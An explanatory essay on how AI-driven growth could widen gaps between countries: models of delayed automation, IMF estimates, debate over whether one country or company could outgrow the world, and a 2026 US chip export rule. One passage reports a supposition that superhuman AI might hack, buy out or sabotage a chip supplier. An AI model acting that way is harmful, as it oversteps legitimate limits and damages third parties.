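Suppose a rich country has twice the income per person of a poorer one and both grow at 2% a year. AI then raises the rich country's growth to 10%, and the poorer country gets the same increase ten years later.

Over those ten years the rich country's income rises 2.59-fold and the poorer country's 1.22-fold. The ratio between them widens by a factor of 2.1, from 2 to about 4.3. After that both grow at 10% and the ratio stays at 4.3, although the poorer country was never more than ten years late. For a rise in growth from *g*<sub>0</sub> to *g*<sub>1</sub> and a delay of *D* years, the ratio widens by a factor of

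$$\left(\frac{1+g_1}{1+g_0}\right)^{D}$$

Coefficient Giving's *The Staggering Welfare Consequences of Catch-Up Growth After AI* (2026) compares lags between countries to gaps between cyclists in the Tour de France. When the leader starts downhill, a thirty-second gap becomes a longer stretch of road, even if the cyclist behind pedals just as hard.

If the leader's growth rate kept rising, the gap would keep widening, because the follower would always grow at the leader's rate from ten years earlier.

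### Coefficient Giving's model

Coefficient Giving modeled what such a delay would cost developing countries, and *Catch-up growth after AI* (Latham-Proença, 2026) explains the equations. In the model, a firm automates a task once machines can do it more cheaply than people, and machine costs fall by a steady percentage each year. Most tasks are moderately difficult, so automation starts slowly, speeds up, and slows again when only the hardest tasks remain. In the central scenario, the frontier economies go from today's level of automation to full automation in 15 years.

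Their growth rises from 2% to 18% a year over the same period. It reaches 7.7% when machines do half of the work people do now, and 12.1% when they do three quarters.

A poorer country follows the same automation curve *D* years later. The delay is

$$D = h \log_2 R$$

where *h* is the number of years machine costs take to halve. *R* is the country's cost disadvantage, meaning how many times higher its machine costs are, relative to its labour costs, than at the frontier. If *R* is 10, machine costs have to halve about 3.3 times before automation pays as well there as it first did at the frontier. With a halving every three years, that takes ten years.

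In one of Coefficient Giving's examples, a robot costs 50,000 dollars a year to own and run. It saves money in Seattle, where the worker it replaces costs 65,000 dollars a year, but not in Lilongwe, Malawi, where a worker costs 2,000. If wages were the only difference, *R* would be 32.5 and the robot would become worthwhile in Lilongwe 15 years later than in Seattle. The real difference is probably smaller. Latham-Proença points out that a Malawian accountant may earn a thirtieth of a Seattle accountant's wage but also process fewer accounts, so the cost per account differs much less.

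Coefficient Giving gives four reasons to expect poorer countries to automate later:

- More of their output comes from physical work such as farming and mining, which AI will probably automate after office work.
- Machines are expensive, and poorer countries have less money and pay higher interest.
- Low wages make it less profitable to replace workers.
- Automation also needs reliable electricity, internet connections, data and skilled managers, all of which are scarcer there.

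The formula for *D* covers all of these except the mix of physical and office work.

Latham-Proença sets *D* at ten years, based mainly on Comin and Mestieri's data. Slow adopters got the internet and personal computers about six years after fast ones, and mobile phones about eight years after. Latham-Proença adds a few more years to account for lower intensity of use. The formula also gives ten years, but this is weak support because the formula relies on a tenfold cost disadvantage that nobody has measured.

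### What a ten-year delay would cost

The central scenario covers the 5.4 billion people in low- and middle-income countries outside China, whose average income is $4,200 a year. After 25 years, the delay leaves them with about a fifth of the income they would have had by automating at the same time as the frontier. The total shortfall is worth about $1.2 quadrillion today, or roughly eleven years of current world output.

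They would still be much richer than they are now. Under the model's equations, their average income after 25 years would be about 22,000 dollars with the delay and 108,000 without it. The fivefold gap is between their incomes with and without the delay, not between rich and poor countries.

The size of the gap depends heavily on how much work machines take over. The table shows how many times higher income would be without the delay, once the gap has stopped widening.

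| Share of today's human work automated | Frontier growth reached | 5-year delay | 10-year delay | 20-year delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 7.7% | 1.3 | 1.8 | 3.1 |
| 75% | 12.1% | 1.7 | 2.7 | 7.5 |
| 100% | 18% | 2.2 | 5.0 | 24.5 |

The delay would have a much smaller effect on the speed of the overall takeoff, because these countries produce only about a fifth of world output. Leaving aside population growth, world output in the central scenario would grow by an average of about 12.5% a year over the 25 years, compared with about 13.4% if every country automated at once. A takeoff could therefore be very fast while most people were not yet taking part. The model leaves out trade, though, so it can't show whether the frontier economies would run short of minerals or other goods they buy from the rest of the world.

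A faster takeoff might also shorten the delay. If machine costs halved every 18 months instead of every three years, a country with a tenfold disadvantage would be only five years behind. This resembles Hanson's view that whatever speeds up invention also speeds up copying. But cheaper machines would not make a country build power lines or train technicians twice as fast, so the delay would probably shrink by less than the formula implies.

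Coefficient Giving describes four possible outcomes after the 25 years. If growth stays high everywhere, the fivefold gap remains. If the boost from AI fades, the gap closes, because the boost lasts longer in the countries that received it later. If growth keeps accelerating, the gap keeps widening. Developing countries could also grow faster than the frontier and catch up, which would be easier if growth then came mainly from ideas they could copy for free. Coefficient Giving doesn't want to count on this, since it expects the gains from AI to depend on expensive machines.

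### Transitions that were never completed

The model assumes, with little historical support, that every country eventually automates as much as the leaders. Many countries still lack reliable electricity more than a century after its invention, and Comin and Mestieri's intensity gaps suggest that adopting technologies late was often a smaller problem than using them less once they arrived. In 1800, income per person in Britain was about five times that in Mali. Coefficient Giving puts the ratio today at about 25.

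A permanent shortfall would have very different effects from a delay. Suppose the frontier automates everything, while a poorer country stops after machines have taken over half of its human work. In the model, AI would then add 16 percentage points to growth at the frontier and fewer than 6 in the poorer country. The gap between the poorer country's income and what full automation would have given it would double about every seven years for as long as those growth rates lasted. Latham-Proença acknowledges that the boost could be smaller as well as later, and that no value of *D* can represent a smaller boost.

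AI could also close off the usual way for poor countries to catch up. Countries such as South Korea began by exporting goods that low wages made cheap to produce, and invested the earnings in better factories. If robots in rich countries can make clothes and electronics for less, low wages will no longer attract those industries. Countries with copper or other minerals that robot makers need could still export them, but this would help far fewer people than factory jobs did.

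Coefficient Giving concedes that its main argument would matter much less if robots turn out to be hard to build. AI would then automate mostly office work, growth at the frontier would level off sooner, and poorer countries could use their large numbers of young workers to specialise in physical goods.

### The IMF's smaller numbers

In *The Global Impact of AI*, Cerutti, Garcia Pascual and colleagues (2025) at the International Monetary Fund (IMF) expect a similar ranking of countries but far smaller effects. They use the IMF's model of the world economy, which includes trade, investment and exchange rates. They assume that AI raises American productivity over ten years by 1.5% in a low case and 4.3% in a high one. They scale this gain for each region by its exposure, which is the share of workers in jobs that AI could affect, and its preparedness, which combines digital infrastructure,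 skills, innovation and regulation. The United States scores 0.77 for preparedness and low-income countries score 0.35, so even with equal exposure, low-income countries' productivity gain would be less than half as large.

| Region | Extra output after ten years, low case | High case |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 1.8% | 5.4% |
| European Union and Switzerland | 1.5% | 4.4% |
| China | 1.2% | 3.5% |
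| Low-income countries | 0.9% | 2.7% |
| World | 1.3% | nearly 4% |

Even in the high case, AI adds only about half a percentage point a year to American growth. Over the decade, US output rises by less than 3% relative to that of low-income countries. With a boost that small, a ten-year delay would cost a country about 5% of its income, compared with 80% in Coefficient Giving's central scenario.

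The two models also treat poorer countries differently. In the IMF's main scenarios, all regions start benefiting at the same time but some benefit less, while Coefficient Giving's model gives every country the same eventual boost but delays it for some. In the history Comin and Mestieri describe, poorer countries had both disadvantages, so each model probably leaves out part of the problem.

Most of the difference in size comes from what the modellers assume AI can do. Cerutti and colleagues chose productivity gains between the estimates of Acemoglu and of Aghion and Bunel, both based on cost savings in a limited share of tasks. Their model leaves out machines replacing workers. They measure exposure by people's jobs, and note that this may understate the gains where AI improves robots. Coefficient Giving assumes that machines eventually do all the work, including most physical work, so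 a shortage of workers no longer limits growth.

The 18% growth rate is a further assumption, which Latham-Proença takes from a numerical scenario by the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh. In that scenario, a dollar's worth of machines produces 50 cents of output a year and wears out at 10% a year. People invest 56% of output, so the stock of machines grows by 0.56 × 50% − 10% = 18% a year. If they invested 25%, closer to what most countries invest now, growth would be only 2.5%. Returns would be much higher in a fully automated economy, so people might well invest more, but nobody knows whether they would invest as much as 56%.

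The IMF's figures fit AI's effect on output so far much better than Coefficient Giving's do. But they are little evidence of whether a takeoff will happen, because Cerutti and colleagues assume the productivity gain, just as Coefficient Giving assumes full automation. The disagreement is therefore mostly about how much work, including physical work, machines will be able to do, and neither model predicts that.

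### What could bring adoption forward

In Coefficient Giving's formula, halving a country's cost disadvantage shortens its delay by one halving period, whatever the starting point. A country that cut its disadvantage from tenfold to fivefold would wait seven years instead of ten. With full automation, the eventual gap would be about threefold instead of fivefold. Lower interest rates, lower tariffs on machines and more reliable electricity would all reduce the disadvantage.

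Some of the delay is sensible, however. A firm in Lilongwe that used the robot at today's cost would lose 48,000 dollars a year, and a government that subsidised it would waste public money. Power supplies, roads and technical training seem safer investments, because they raise output whether or not robots become cheap.

Very high returns could also speed up adoption. Comin and Mestieri's lags come from technologies with ordinary payoffs, such as tractors and telephones, and investors might move much faster if an automated factory paid for itself in a year. Latham-Proença thinks high returns would help where weak incentives cause the delay. High returns might do little where a country lacks electricity, skills or foreign currency, or where robot makers sell first to customers in high-wage countries, who can pay more.

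AI may remove some of these obstacles. A chemical plant that can't find enough engineers could get much of the advice it needs from a model over the internet, at a small fraction of the cost of hiring them. This would help plants that mainly lack knowledge more than plants that have power for only half the day.

Cerutti and colleagues tested a scenario in which emerging and low-income countries raise their AI preparedness to the level of the best performers in their own group. Their gap with rich countries narrows but does not close, partly because fewer of their workers have jobs that AI can help with.

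Cerutti and colleagues also modelled a shortage of chips and other AI technology, which export controls might cause. The shortage halves the productivity gain in low-income countries and in emerging economies other than China. These countries lose about one percentage point of output on average compared with the high case, and the effect of AI on growth becomes more than three times as large in the United States as in low-income countries.

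## Whether the leading countries could outgrow the rest

A country can fall far behind through delay alone, but a leading country might also keep its technology from others on purpose. In Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), Davidson tentatively concludes that the United States or China could come to produce more than 99% of world output without attacking anyone, but only with a large, well-coordinated effort to stop others from copying its technology. He does not address whether other countries would use force to prevent this.

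Such an effort would also affect how fast the takeoff goes, because countries that stop trading and sharing ideas stop helping each other grow.

### Why a larger economy might pull away

When all countries grow at the same steady rate, their relative sizes don't change. American output is about eight times British output. If both grow at 3% a year, American output will still be about eight times as large in a century.

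This changes if larger economies grow faster. Davidson expects this because output can pay for AI workers, which raise output again. If each country relies only on its own output, the largest has the most to put into the loop. Davidson draws his graphs with the formula

$$Y(t) = \frac{Y_0}{1 - kY_0t}$$

Here *Y*<sub>0</sub> is a country's starting output, *t* is the number of years and *k* is a constant. The formula describes an economy whose growth rate at any moment is *k* times its output. Suppose *k* is 0.001, the leading country starts with an output of 60, and the rest of the world, acting as one economy, starts with 40.

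| Year | Leader's output | Leader's growth rate | Rest's output | Rest's growth rate | Leader's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 6% | 40 | 4% | 60% |
| 5 | 86 | 9% | 50 | 5% | 63% |
| 10 | 150 | 15% | 67 | 7% | 69% |
| 15 | 600 | 60% | 100 | 10% | 86% |
| 16 | 1,500 | 150% | 111 | 11% | 93% |

The leader has no better technology in this example. It pulls away only because it started larger. (Its output becomes infinite shortly before year 17, so the formula must fail before then.)

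If one economy stays a fixed number of years ahead of another, the gap in their sizes widens when growth speeds up, as it does for two AI projects a fixed time apart. Davidson gives the example of an economy 50% larger than another, which puts it about 14 years ahead at 3% growth. If output eventually doubled every two years and the lead stayed at 14 years, the larger economy would be 128 times the size of the smaller.

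The leading countries could outgrow the rest in this way only if growth keeps accelerating. Davidson acknowledges that most economists don't expect AI to speed up growth much. In Restrepo's model, growth stays exponential even after AI takes over all the essential work, so a lead of this kind would stay the same size.

The leader would also eventually stop growing, when technology reached its limits, and other countries could then catch up. Davidson thinks a leader might prevent this by claiming resources in space while it was ahead, since less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth. A country with 90% of world output that claimed 90% of the resources in space would make its lead last.

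### More than half of world output

Few countries rely only on their own output. Singapore is tiny but rich, largely because it trades with everyone else. If the countries other than the leader trade freely with each other, the formula should treat them as a single economy, which may well be larger than the leader's.

The United States produces about a quarter of world output. If it started with an output of 25 and the rest of the world with 75, and *k* were the same as before, it would at first grow at 2.5% a year while the rest grew at 7.5%. After ten years its share would have fallen to 10%. A country or trading bloc therefore needs more than half of world output before it can outgrow the rest by itself.

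Davidson thinks a lead in AI could take the United States past that mark. He compares it to Britain, whose share of world output rose from 1% in 1500 to 8% in 1900. The United States now produces one dollar for every three the rest of the world produces. If that ratio also rose eightfold, to eight dollars for every three, the American share would be 72%. The same calculation puts China's share at two thirds.

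The comparison is a weak guide to what AI would do. Britain's rise took four centuries, and more than half of that time had passed before Watt patented his steam engine. Britain also started so small that the rest of the world's share of the economy only had to fall from 99% to 92%. An equivalent American rise would cut that share from 75% to 28%. Hanson used Britain to argue that early adopters gain only a little over their close neighbours.

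A group of allies might reach half of world output more easily. By Davidson's rough figures, the United States, the European Union, Japan, Britain, Canada and Australia together produce 50.5% of it. Without Canada, they would fall below half, although adding South Korea and Taiwan could make up for the loss.

Allies might also hesitate because some of them could be outgrown next. If 51 of 100 equal partners can outgrow the other 49, then 26 of the 51 can later do the same to the remaining 25. Davidson doubts that this risk would stop them, because a shared ideology could hold a bloc together, and a single country's government could prevent its own regions from breaking away.

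The need for half of world output comes from assuming that every country gets the same AI at the same time. If better AI gives the leader a larger *k*, it can start from a smaller share. A country with a quarter of world output would grow faster than all the others combined if its *k* were more than three times theirs. It would have to keep that advantage until its share passed half, so the outcome depends heavily on how quickly other countries get equally good technology.

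### Inputs that no country makes alone

A single number for output doesn't show which goods it includes. A growing economy needs chips, roads, machine tools and chemicals, and no country makes all of them. The Council on Foreign Relations' *AI's Economic Winners* lists several dominant suppliers. Besides ASML and TSMC, they include Japan, which makes roughly 90% of two types of material that chip factories need, and China, which dominates the mining and processing of rare earths. TSMC has committed 165 billion dollars to factories in Arizona, but forecasts put the American share of advanced chip production at only about 28% in 2032. The Council concludes that no country can win economically on its own.

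Davidson replies that a leader might accept the losses from separation because they wouldn't last long. If a sudden end to trade cut every country's output to a third, recovery would take 37 years at 3% growth, but about 19 months if output doubled every year. In that scenario, a leader with more than half of world output before the break would still have more than half afterwards. It could also negotiate better terms by threatening to leave, or reduce its dependence gradually, which Davidson finds especially plausible.

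Recovery would take longer if an economy's growth rate depends on its size, as in the formula. An economy growing at 60% a year would slow to 20% if its output fell by two-thirds, and would take more than three years to recover instead of less than two.

Davidson's example also assumes that everyone loses the same proportion of their output. Countries that kept ASML might lose less than a leader that had to reinvent ASML's machines. If the leader's output fell from 60 to 20 while the other countries' output fell only from 40 to 20, the leader would no longer have a majority. So whether the leader would gain from separating depends on its share of world output and on which inputs it lacks.

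### How much growth comes from foreign ideas

Separation would also cut countries off from each other's research. Economists have tried to measure how much that research matters, and most estimates are large.

The best-known estimates of how research in one country affects productivity in others come from *International R&D Spillovers* (1995). Coe and Helpman compared productivity in 22 countries with each country's own past business research and with that of other countries, giving more weight to the countries it imported more from. Both domestic and foreign research had large effects on productivity.

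*International R&D Spillovers and Institutions* (Coe, Helpman and Hoffmaister, 2008) extended the work to 24 countries and to 2004. In its simplest estimate, 10% more research at home goes with 0.9% higher productivity, and 10% more research abroad goes with 2% higher productivity. The foreign effect is smaller when the estimate accounts for years of schooling. Countries gain more from foreign research if they have better universities, stronger patent protection and easier conditions for business.

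These are averages. Cause and effect are also hard to separate, because both research and productivity rose over time in almost every country. Coe and colleagues mention a reanalysis of the original data whose preferred method found no significant effect of foreign research. Luintel and Khan, in *Are International R&D Spillovers Costly for the United States?*, found that the effects differ greatly among ten rich countries and that the United States appears to lose from them on balance.

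Patents provide another kind of evidence, because inventors pay to protect an idea in countries where they expect people to use it. *International technology diffusion* (Eaton and Kortum, 1999) combines data on patents, research and productivity in the five leading research economies. It estimates that research done abroad is about two thirds as potent as research done at home, and that American and Japanese research together drives at least two thirds of growth in each of the five countries. An earlier version, *International Patenting and Technology Diffusion* (Eaton and Kortum, 1994), attributes about half of American productivity growth to foreign technology.

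If the patent estimates are right, even a technological leader has depended heavily on other countries' ideas. Smaller countries depend on them far more. In *International Technology Diffusion*, a survey of this research, Keller (2004) attributes 90% or more of productivity growth in most countries to ideas from abroad.

The two-thirds figure can be used to estimate roughly how much isolation would slow growth. Suppose the two sides again start with outputs of 60 and 40, and each side's growth rate in Davidson's formula depends on its own output plus some fraction of the other's.

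| Value of the other side's output, relative to one's own | Time for the leader to grow tenfold | Leader's share at that point |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15 years | 86% |
| Two thirds | About 10.5 years | 65% |
| Equal | 9 years | 60% |

Sharing makes this takeoff both faster and more equal. By the time the leader has grown tenfold, the rest of the world has also grown tenfold if both sides share everything, but only 2.5-fold if they share nothing. The leader would therefore isolate itself only if it cared more about its share of the world economy than about its own income over the next decade or so.

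The illustration applies an estimate about research to total output, and that estimate is based on human researchers in the late twentieth century. If AI did nearly all research and most of that AI ran in one country, that country would lose much less by ignoring foreign ideas, while other countries would have even more to gain from its ideas.

### Why the leader's AI would work abroad

The objection Davidson takes most seriously is that followers can copy technologies the leader had to discover. When OpenAI announced its reasoning model o1, it published a graph of how performance improved with more computing time, and Davidson thinks the graph alone made such systems much easier to reproduce. Followers can also train their models on a better model's answers, a method called distillation, and they can buy a robot or a phone and take it apart to see how it works.

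Selling AI abroad makes copying easier, and the leading country's companies would have strong reasons to sell. AI that does mental work is most valuable when combined with workers, factories and raw materials, and most of these are outside the United States. Davidson's example is an American AI system that directs German workers in an existing German factory to make better robots. The German firm may keep most of the profit if several American companies compete to provide the AI, but a sole provider can charge a monopoly price. In both cases the robots are in Germany, where they can build the next generation, and the German government can tax the factory.

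To prevent this, the American government would have to ban sales that benefit both buyer and seller. Neither company has much reason to care that other German firms also learn from the sale how to make the robots. The ban would reduce American income and send some customers to Chinese competitors. Davidson doubts the United States would impose it on other democracies unless a small group had seized power. He thinks a bloc of democracies is more likely to try to outgrow authoritarian countries.

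So far, people around the world mostly use American language models. A study by the think tank RAND of website visits in 135 countries, cited by the Council on Foreign Relations, found that 93% of visits to major American and Chinese models in August 2025 went to American ones. Earlier that year, a new model from the Chinese company DeepSeek had raised China's share to 13% within two months, but the share then fell back to about 6%. If American companies restricted access, they would struggle to keep customers who switch this easily.

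However, the most capable models have begun to reach other countries later. Leicht writes in *Beware the Permanent Periphery* that no firm or government outside the United States was among the first organisations to receive Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 in April 2026. The American government intervened when Anthropic wanted to expand access. By late May, a handful of American firms had a two-month head start. The government later used its export-control powers in a dispute with Anthropic, effectively cutting off worldwide access to Claude Fable 5.

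A two-month delay matters little at today's pace, but if the value of AI doubled every month, users abroad would have AI worth only a quarter as much as the leader's.

Leicht expects AI companies to remain under pressure to favour American customers, because they want to prevent distillation and misuse and may not have enough computing power for everyone. They could have these motives without any plan to outgrow the rest of the world. Leicht advises other rich countries to offer sites and electricity for American data centres in return for guaranteed access. They could also invest in things that AI companies will still need, such as chip equipment and skilled manufacturing. Countries that tried to build everything themselves would probably end up with worse AI and little to trade.

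### Copying at human speed

Daniel Kokotajlo thinks Davidson overestimates how much copying would help. Suppose engineers need a year to take apart a new product and make their own version. If the leading country's technology advances a hundred times faster than normal, it makes a century of ordinary progress in that year, so the copy is far out of date by the time it is finished. Leaks would also become rarer once AI systems had replaced the human researchers who might talk to a spy or move to a competitor.

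Davidson answered that whatever speeds up invention should speed up imitation at least as much, because an imitator starts with clues. This was close to Hanson's view in the debate over local takeoff. It turned out that Davidson was assuming the imitators would have AI almost as good as the inventors', while Kokotajlo was assuming that only the leader would have superhuman AI, for at least several months.

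How much a six-month lead would matter depends on the speed of the software intelligence explosion. In *AI 2027*, a scenario Kokotajlo co-wrote, when the leading project is working at a hundred times normal speed, a project six months behind does not yet have AI as good as the best human researchers. Davidson estimated that such a lead might be like having a thousand times as many researchers, who also think four times as fast and are much smarter. He accepted that German engineers with six-month-old AI might then be unable to keep up.

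But software can't keep improving forever on the same chips. Davidson expects Germany to get AI about as good as the leader's once the leader's progress slows. If robots and factories still needed many years to multiply, Germany would have time to recover. Kokotajlo expects the industrial explosion to overlap with the software one, and to be so fast that the leader already has more than half of the useful economy by the time others catch up. He thinks even a country as small as Israel could do this with a six-month lead, if nobody attacked or blockaded it.

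The disagreement is therefore largely about how fast machines could build more machines. A country with 5% of the world's machines and factories would have to expand them 19-fold to match everyone else's, even if the others stood still. To do that in six months, it would have to double them about every six weeks. Davidson expects that soon after human-level AI, a doubling would take about a year, so the country's machines and factories would grow only 1.4-fold in six months.

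They also disagreed about companies such as ASML. Davidson thinks a leading AI company would get better chipmaking machines sooner by working with ASML than by replacing it. That would give ASML a strong bargaining position, because it could wait six months and sell to the company in second place. Kokotajlo replied that if ASML didn't cooperate, superhuman AI might hack it, buy it, hire away its staff or pay its suppliers to deliver elsewhere, and then build its own machines in less than six months.

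Davidson doubted this, because ASML keeps some of its knowledge on computers without an internet connection and some only in its employees' heads. Its factories also contain equipment that suppliers took many years to produce. A newcomer would probably need many months to catch up, even with much better engineers. He conceded that ASML would lose its advantage if the leader could hold back all its competitors for years, for example through sabotage, because ASML would then have no one else to sell to.

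Research on technology transfer gives Davidson some support. Keller explains that people can write down only part of what they know about a technology and usually have to teach the rest in person. In a set of transfers from companies to their own foreign branches, passing on the knowledge made up almost 20% of the project's total cost on average, and 36% for machinery. If willing partners find it this expensive, an outsider would probably find it harder to reproduce ASML's machines from stolen files. But the same difficulty would slow down countries trying to copy the leader, and Keller concludes that international diffusion is "neither inevitable nor automatic", so the research doesn't clearly favour either side.

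### Whether one company could do it

A company might find it easier than a country to keep its discoveries to itself, because it can refuse sales that would help its competitors. Davidson thinks it unlikely but plausible that a company could outgrow the rest of the world. It would first need a monopoly on the best AI, which it might get by automating its research before anyone else and then buying most of the world's chips. It would then need more machines, buildings and equipment than everyone else combined.

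He puts the value of the world's physical capital at about 400 trillion dollars. Suppose the company bought 1 trillion dollars' worth and had nine months before a competitor matched its AI. If its capital doubled every month, it would have 512 trillion dollars' worth by then. If its capital doubled every year, it would take nearly nine years to reach 400 trillion.

Davidson at first thought monthly doubling was too fast. He later thought the company had a better chance, because its robots would come from AI that had already gone through a software explosion and could be far better than the first human-level systems. The company would still have to overcome its government, which would have obvious security reasons to intervene before a private firm controlled most of the world's industry.

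### The American chip rule of November 2026

The United States already tries to slow the spread of AI to China by restricting exports of advanced chips. Chinese companies partly avoided these limits by renting American chips in other countries' data centres. On 15 November 2026 the US Commerce Department's export control agency, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), announced a rule against this. The agency says the rule is meant to stop anyone from getting around the existing restrictions through remote computing in third countries (BIS 2026).

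According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's summary, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026), the rule requires suppliers to obtain a licence for advanced chips if they know that a data centre will use them to provide significant computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or other countries under an American arms embargo. The threshold is equivalent to about 760 Nvidia H100 chips, added up across linked data centres. Data centres that already provide this much have 90 days to obtain a licence. The rule also requires licences for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for many American-owned companies.

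The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports some early effects, based on unnamed sources. The Chinese developer Moonshot usually releases a major model every six months, but expects to take a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing power. Another developer, Z.AI, had planned to release its next flagship model in November but has fallen behind, partly because American companies have become better at preventing distillation. The new rule could delay the release until early 2027 or later.

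Doubling the time between Moonshot's releases from six months to a year would increase its average lag by only a third, if each new model matched the best American model of six months earlier on the day it came out. Moonshot would be 6 to 12 months behind with releases every six months, or 9 on average, and 6 to 18 months behind with yearly releases, or 12 on average. The lag would grow more if a shortage of chips also made each new model worse.

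Limits on chips and limits on copying reinforce each other. Reuters' *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals As Chip Curbs Bite* (2026) reports that copying through distillation could undercut the chip controls, because it lets Chinese developers build on American capabilities. Developers can also respond to the controls by using chips more efficiently. While its larger model was delayed, Z.AI released one with 750 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and says a new design lets this model match others three to four times its size.

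The controls mostly affect who develops AI. A Chinese factory can still use the models that Chinese companies have already trained. The Business Times reports that data centres elsewhere in Asia have begun looking for American customers to replace Chinese ones, so the chips may stay in use, with American companies using a larger share of them.

Outgrowing China would require restricting AI services, robots and the products they make, as well as chips. American policy isn't moving consistently in that direction. The November rule also repealed most of the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, including a category for controlling exports of model weights, the files that contain a trained model. China could retaliate by restricting the rare earths that American companies need, which would slow American growth.
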